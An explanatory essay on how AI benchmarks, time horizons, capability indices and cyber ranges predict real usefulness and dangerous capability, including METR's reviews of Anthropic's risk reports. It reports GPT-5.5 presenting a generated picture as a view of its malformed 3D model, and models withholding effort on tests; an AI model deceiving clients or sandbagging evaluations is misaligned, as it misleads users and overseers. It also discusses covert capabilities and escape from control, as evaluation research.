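A benchmark can contain the right tasks and still accept work that a user would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a study in which four maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source program, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Five models wrote the changes in attempts to fix 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, which scores a fix by running automatic tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change.

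Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the models' success rates were still 24 points lower under human review than under the automatic tests (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points lower before it. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the program.

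Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't fix the reported problem. The kind of failure varied between models with nearly the same score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the automatic tests on 63 of the 95 issues and GPT-5 on 61, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality.

A constant loss of this size would greatly shorten a time horizon. If review halved a model's success rate at every task length, the reviewed rate would never exceed 50%, so the model could not reach the 91% in the delegation example even on very short tasks. METR's data don't show whether the loss is constant. The human-written fixes in the study changed only about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR comparison covered one model and 18 tasks with changes averaging over 500 lines, and METR's own staff reviewed the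 work. Success dropped substantially there too, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show whether the loss is larger on longer tasks.

METR does not consider the gap a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. But METR told the maintainers not to reject a change for lacking new tests, which made the standard lower than usual. None of the models was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later ones may do better.

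The gap might also be growing. The success rate under review rose more slowly than the success rate on the automatic tests, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that were the best when released. A correction worked out for older models may therefore not apply to new ones.

The Remote Labor Index has a clearer example of this problem. Human judging is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its average acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human judges' 3.3%. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. But the AI judge still put the models in nearly the right order. A test can rank models well and be badly wrong about how often a client would accept their work,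 which is the figure used in the delegation formula.

One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests how this can happen. A client asked for a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude, malformed 3D model, but it also made an attractive picture with an image generator and presented it as a view of the model. Catching the deception required opening the 3D file in the right program, and AI judges often lack that skill too.

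### From success rates to time saved

In the first half of 2025, METR tested whether using AI as an assistant saves developers time. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, most taking an hour or two, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to make them faster.

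The best models of the time could fix 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, but this success rate is a poor measure of time saved. If a task takes two hours by hand and the model succeeds half the time, using it saves time on average only if prompting, waiting and checking take less than an hour in total. This assumes that a failed attempt is no help, so the developer still spends two hours on the task. Neither accuracy nor a time horizon includes the time spent prompting, waiting and checking. Kwa writes that converting horizons into time saved would require detailed records of how long people spend on each of these activities, such as tool logs or screen recordings.

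METR (2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, they took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

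METR thinks AI probably saved more time than these figures suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. It was also hard to record time accurately when developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

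The developers already had a rough idea of which tasks suited AI, and they spoiled the experiment by choosing accordingly. A formal difficulty scale is useful in deployment only if it predicts success better than the judgement of people who know the work. That judgement can be poor, as the developers' expectations in the first study showed, but neither experiment compared it with predictions based on a horizon or a demand rating.

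The two experiments also can't show whether horizons or accuracy better predict time saved. Both measures rose between the first study and the second, and so did the developers' experience with the tools.

### The case for accuracy on realistic tasks

A simpler way to predict deployment results is to make the test resemble the job and report the share of tasks a model completes. If the test tasks are a random sample of a company's work, and people grade the results as they would in practice, accuracy estimates the success rate the company can expect. This requires no difficulty scale or assumption about the shape of a curve. With 300 tasks and a success rate of 91%, the 95% interval is about 3 percentage points either way. METR's suite, by contrast, is not a random sample of anyone's work. Kwa notes that benchmark developers mostly build tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within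 a year or two.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of this kind, including the Remote Labor Index. They expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they conclude that high scores would not mean a model could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

Epoch AI tried the approach on its own staff's work, giving six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the grading criteria. A model could reach that average without completing any task to an acceptable standard. Hong (2026) describes a repeat of the test with newer models in *How good are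 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of them met the standard that Epoch AI sets for employees. Two of those models had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The index measures models relative to one another, so a model can lead it without being able to do an employee's work. It can also mislead when a user needs one particular skill. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A company choosing a model for programming would do better with the software engineering score, whether it is an ability estimate or a plain percentage, because the choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of statistic.

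Even with a good sample of realistic tasks, though, overall accuracy doesn't show which tasks are worth delegating, and it becomes out of date if the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a model succeeds on 98% of a company's short tasks and 58% of its long ones, and 80% of the tasks are short. Its accuracy is 90%, so in the delegation example the company would lose 10 per task by handing over everything, but it would gain 70 per task by handing over only the short ones. If the company had equal numbers of short and long tasks, the same model's accuracy would be 78%.

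The company could solve both problems without a breakdown point by reporting accuracy separately for short and long tasks. A fitted curve is useful when there are too few tasks at each level to measure success directly, or when the company wants to predict results at a level it hasn't tested. In the second case, the prediction depends most on the curve's shape, which testers know least about.

Stress tests can reveal differences between models with nearly equal scores, but a realistic test may already include the relevant stress. If a company's emails are long and full of typing errors, a random sample will include emails like that. Testing each kind of stress separately is more useful when a condition is rare in the sample or may get worse later. Rare, severe failures are the clearest reason to measure more than accuracy, since even 300 realistic tasks may contain none.

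### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would use several methods to predict results on the same real work before the outcomes were known. Researchers could collect recent tasks from about ten organisations in different fields. To avoid the selection effect in METR's second experiment, the sample should include both tasks that staff would normally keep for themselves and tasks they would refuse to do without AI. People who know the work would estimate how long each task takes, and a program would rate its demands.

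The researchers would then choose about ten models, including several pairs with accuracies within 2 points of each other but different slopes, stress results or consistency. They would assign tasks to models at random, so that no model got an easier set. For every task, they would record five predictions of the chance of success:

- the model's accuracy on standard benchmarks
- its accuracy on separate, realistic tasks of the same kind
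- its time-horizon curve, applied to the estimated human time
- a prediction from the rated demands
- its accuracy on realistic tasks, adjusted for its stress and consistency results.

People at each organisation would judge the work without knowing which model had produced it. They would also record the time spent on checking and repairs and the damage from any failure, then check the work again some weeks later for faults that appear only in use. To measure a success rate near 91% to within 2 points, the study would need about 790 tasks per model, or nearly 8,000 for ten models. Experts would have a lot of work to grade, but the same tasks would be used to test all five predictions.

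The Brier score would show which method predicted best. The researchers should also calculate how much a user would have gained by following each method when a failure costs 100, 900 or 9,900, because a method with a slightly better Brier score might still lead to the same decisions. They should keep some organisations and some later models out of the data used to develop the predictions, because users need forecasts for new work and new systems.

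If accuracy on realistic tasks predicted reliability as well as the curves and ratings did, most users would have little reason to use anything more complicated. If accuracy became a much worse predictor when the mix of tasks changed, and the curves did not, breakdown points would be worth measuring for organisations whose work is changing. The matched pairs would test the strongest claim, that models with the same accuracy can differ in reliability in ways a slope or a stress test predicts. If the two models in each pair did equally well at work, those measures would describe real differences between models but wouldn't help anyone choose one.

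## Do breakdown points predict dangerous capability?

Companies that give work to a model usually need it to succeed nearly every time, but someone using it to cause harm may need only one success. A model that fails nine times out of ten at breaking into computer networks would make a poor security tester but would still be a serious threat. Assessments of dangerous capability therefore have to cover the low end of the success curve as well as its 50% point.

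### When one success is enough

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). This probability is called pass@k, here with k = 20.

The ranking of models X and Y from the earlier comparison reverses again under this standard. At a success rate of 10%, X can do tasks more than ten times as long as Y can. X's success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, which makes it a worse assistant for short, unchecked work but more dangerous on long projects.

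A model can be well below a task's difficulty and still succeed if it gets enough attempts. The table uses the logistic curve with a discrimination of 1:

| Difficulty minus ability | Success per attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 logits | 12% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 4 logits | 1.8% | 30% | over 99.9% |
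| 6 logits | 0.25% | 5% | 92% |

A gap of six logits gives good protection against 20 attempts and almost none against 1,000. A safe margin therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make.

These figures assume independent attempts, but real models often fail a given task every time. Even then, an attacker who doesn't care which network they break into can try several. If a model always breaks into one network in ten and never into the others, trying 20 networks gives the attacker about an 88% chance of breaking into at least one.

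Detection helps more. If each failed attempt carries a 20% chance that someone notices and stops the attacker for good, the chance of ever succeeding is at most 36%, no matter how many attempts the attacker plans.

Some dangers require more than rare success. To automate AI research, a model would have to succeed at long projects repeatedly, so the middle and top of the curve matter for that risk too.

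### The inability argument

Developers often argue that a model poses little risk because it can't do something that a harmful project requires. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can complete the harmful project without a certain step.
2. The model fails at that step because it lacks the ability.
3. No person or other tool will do the step instead.
4. The model can't reach the goal by another route.

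The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide to the practices of leading AI developers, calls this kind of test a bottleneck assessment. Experts name the skills they think an ordinary person lacks but would need to cause serious harm, and testers check whether the model can supply them.

The experts may be wrong about which steps are necessary, because they work partly from past cases. The guide describes another method, threat simulation, that doesn't depend on identifying the necessary steps. Novices work through a safe stand-in for a large part of the project, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how often the two groups finish. Such studies need many people. If 5% of novices finish on their own and 15% finish with the model, testers need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

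The second premise fails if the model could do the step under other conditions. It may have withheld effort, or refused, which a grading program can mistake for inability. It may also have had too small a computing budget. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models with different budgets. Each time the budget grew by the same factor, scores rose by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. A failure at one budget is therefore weak evidence about what the model would do with ten times the computing power.

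Help from people is hard to rule out, since a criminal group may already have an expert in the one thing the model can't do. A second model may also make up for the first one's weaknesses.

The last premise holds only if the tester knows every route to the goal. In a separate experiment, AISI found that a frontier model could discover a weakness that took five independent steps to exploit. AISI's engineers could follow the route but found it unintuitive, and they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. People listing the necessary steps in advance might have missed it too.

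If an assessor is 90% sure of each of the four premises and the doubts are unrelated, the probability that all four hold is only 66%. The argument is still strong for a model that fails every necessary step by a wide margin, because help with one step won't be enough. Breakdown points show how wide that margin is, which accuracy can't do because a model that narrowly fails a step and one that is nowhere near passing it may both score zero.

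### Seven stages and one weak point

Suppose a harmful project has seven stages, and a model has to pass all of them. Model P succeeds at 90% on each stage. Model Q succeeds at 100% on six stages and 30% on the other:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per stage | 90% | 90% |
| Finishes unaided | 48% | 30% |
| Finishes at least once in five independent attempts | 96% | 83% |
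| Finishes with an expert's help at the weakest stage | 53% | 100% |

The two models are equally dangerous if judged by average accuracy. P appears more dangerous in a test of the whole project, whether the attacker gets one attempt or five. But an attacker who can handle Q's weak stage would do better with Q, because P has no single weak stage to make up for.

Success rates for each stage also show how much a model might improve in the next round of training. If the developer fixes Q's weak stage, perhaps unintentionally, Q's overall success rate jumps from 30% to 100%. Perfecting any one of P's stages would raise P's rate by only five points. A tester who had seen only the unaided results would have no reason to expect Q's sudden improvement.

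If Q scored 0% at its weak stage, it would be an ideal case for the inability argument because it would never finish unaided, even though its average would still be 86%. But with the right help it would finish every time, so the safety case would depend entirely on the third premise.

Counting completed stages also has a weakness, because the score depends partly on the order of the stages. If every run stops at the first failure, P completes 4.7 stages on average, while Q completes 6.3 if its weak stage comes last and 2.1 if it comes first. Testers should therefore publish how often runs stop at each stage.

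### AISI's cyber exercises

AISI tests models on separate tasks and on long exercises in simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. Its main range, *The Last Ones*, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish *The Last Ones*, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but for assessing danger, it matters most that the rate isn't zero.

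The two models that scored highest on the separate tasks were also the only two that had finished the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports accuracy on the expert tasks in AISI's advanced suite as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts. The tests can't show which of the top two models is more capable.

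The number of steps completed gave an earlier sign of danger than the number of full runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the range, so a pass-or-fail score would have rated it the same as a model that failed at the first step. But it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and its successor, Mythos Preview, averaged 22.

Three of the ten attempts behind that average completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, barely more than a typical run by Opus 4.6. If those seven all stopped at the same place, Mythos Preview resembled Q, and a little help could have made it far more successful, but if they stopped at scattered points, it was closer to P.

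Results changed quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in later tests Mythos Preview finished *The Last Ones* in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also finished a seven-step exercise on an industrial control system, which no model had completed before.

AISI first estimated that cyber capability was doubling every eight months, then revised that to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to the website tokenfeed. A tenfold increase would take about 27 months at the first rate and about 16 at the second, so anyone who planned defences around the first estimate would have been almost a year late. AISI considers its estimates consistent with METR's finding that software capability had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

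Even a correct trend in 50% horizons would give a late warning if a model can be dangerous when it succeeds only rarely. With a slope of 0.6, a model's 10% horizon is about 39 times as long as its 50% horizon, or just over five doublings. If horizons double every 4.7 months, models will succeed at a tenth of tasks of a given length about two years before they succeed at half of them. This calculation relies on the far end of the fitted curve, where there are few results to check it.

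The ranges are easier than well-defended networks because they had no active defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alerts. The results therefore don't account for detection, which can limit an attacker to a few attempts. The ranges do seem to measure skills that matter elsewhere, because the five-step weakness that AISI's model discovered required a similar chain of techniques. The search that found it cost under £150, so 20 attempts at that price would cost under £3,000.

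### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Harmful behaviour, just like severe errors, can be too rare to appear in a test. A model that behaves well on 1,000 independent requests could still misbehave on 3,000 out of a million.

In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to look further ahead by estimating the probability that a request would produce the harmful behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. For a particular harmful text, they could calculate this from the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word, even if the text would appear only once in a billion answers. They then measured how the highest probability in a sample of requests grows with the sample's size.

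The growth follows a regular pattern, so testers can forecast it. Suppose the riskiest of 10 requests has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by a fifth. The riskiest of 1,000 requests then has a chance of about 1 in 7,000, and the riskiest of a million about 1 in 90. A tester could measure the first two values and predict the third. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

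Like a breakdown point, the method measures how close the model is to failing when every result so far looks safe. It assumes that later requests resemble the test requests, which isn't true when an attacker searches for the worst possible request.

Testers can estimate how often a model will complete a long task, even when success is rare, by multiplying its success rates on the task's stages. If a model passes each of seven stages half the time, it should finish in 0.8% of runs, and a tester would need hundreds of full runs to confirm this directly. In 2024 Axel Højmark and colleagues compared such estimates with measured success rates and found that they were often too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test. The method assumes that the model has to pass through every listed stage, so the estimate leaves out any success the model achieves by a shortcut.

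### Anthropic's index as an alarm

Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, to check whether its models are improving faster than before. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that Anthropic combines internal and public benchmarks, so its values aren't comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores of earlier models and another to those of later ones. If the second line is steeper, progress has accelerated.

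Accuracy on one benchmark could hide such a change. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2 on an index like Epoch's. A model that improves from 150 to 160 raises its score from 73% to 95%, and one that improves from 160 to 170 raises it from 95% to 99%. If the first gain took a year and the second took six months, capability grew twice as fast in the second period, but accuracy grew only about a third as fast. An index avoids this by giving more weight to harder benchmarks as models approach the top of easier ones.

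The result depends on where the second line starts. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, starting at Opus 4.5 gave an acceleration of 1.86 times, and starting at Opus 4.6 gave 4.28 times. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the larger figure came from very little data. Mythos Preview was almost six points above the old trend, but Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about one point above it, so Mythos Preview could have been a single jump.

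Scores from later models strengthened the evidence for a lasting change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal research and development data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump fits the scores of the public models alone but not those of the internal models.

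The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection to Epoch's index applies fully here, because a claim of acceleration depends on distances on the scale.

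The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size, because if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating. METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. A later post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a series that began that year, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of progress in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's may have had the same one-time change a year later. The index can't settle which explanation is right, because it measures only how fast models improve.

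### Pretraining loss and the December paper

Pretraining loss, like an index, could serve as an alarm. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this loss. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

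Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic in December. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, but objects that it misses reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the models in the comparison:

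| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their index values are 130, 133 and 140. Loss is an average over a great deal of text, so it has the same problem as headline accuracy on a larger scale.

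Kaplan also objects to how developers might respond to a limit on loss. They could change their measured loss by altering how they train or how they format the test. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be riskier. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Anthropic's alternative is to track several measures together, including overall capability and how much AI speeds up AI research.

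The comparison shows that AECI reflects gains that loss doesn't, but this is not evidence that AECI predicts danger, since the index combines scores on well-specified tasks and neither measure was checked against harmful outcomes. A developer could also train its models to score well on the benchmarks in an index, just as it could adjust its loss.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that use such evidence to argue that catastrophic harm from its models is unlikely. METR has reviewed several sections of these reports, and its criticisms show how far the tests can support that argument.

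In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about models automating AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it considered the staff survey evidence weak. Surveys remained a problem later in the year. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the models themselves were improving about twice as fast.

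The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. One test that had not saturated measured whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model. However, Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview on METR's hardest software tasks, so its 4.5-point lower score on the substitution test was poor evidence that the newer model was less capable.

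Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies on an inability argument in its section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The section's first claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning skills for acting unnoticed. The report lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because a method that would produce a low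 estimate even if the risk were high is no evidence that the risk is low. However, the review had a narrow basis, because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

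The dispute was over a small difference. Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version conceded that the true factor might exceed 2, and METR calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress had accelerated 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An index with an error range from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the true value is above or below 2, so a threshold works as a warning only if the developer acts when the estimate comes near it.

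### Earlier warning, until the tests ran out

Measures of partial progress gave earlier warning than tests of complete success. Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through AISI's main range before any model finished it. An index can also show an acceleration that would not be visible on a nearly saturated benchmark.

There is much less evidence that breakdown measures predict dangerous capability better than accuracy on hard, relevant tasks does. Mythos Preview's score on AISI's expert tasks was also a clear warning, with no curve or index needed. No one has tested which of these measures, recorded in advance, best predicts the next dangerous capability. Until someone does, the main reason to use breakdown measures is that they show how close a failing model is to success and which stage is stopping it.

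Both advantages disappear when a model's ability exceeds what the test can measure. A time horizon above METR's 16-hour ceiling can show that a model is very capable, but not what it can't do, and the inability argument needs a reliable failure. After METR failed to find an upper limit for Mythos 5 in June, it relied on weaker evidence. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue in an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but added that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

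By September METR was relying more on information from the developer. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on what Anthropic provided, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. In its autumn investigation of acceleration, METR studied records and interviewed staff but did not try the unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers have to take these later judgements largely on trust, whereas they can check a published time horizon against the tasks and results.

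Harder tests would restore some of what was lost, and AISI has said it will build them. Direct observation could replace some of the rest. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. These figures can't saturate as a benchmark does, but they describe what models already do inside a company, not what they could do for an attacker. Ajeya Cotra of METR sees a more basic gap. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't yet make claims about risk in a form that outsiders could verify.
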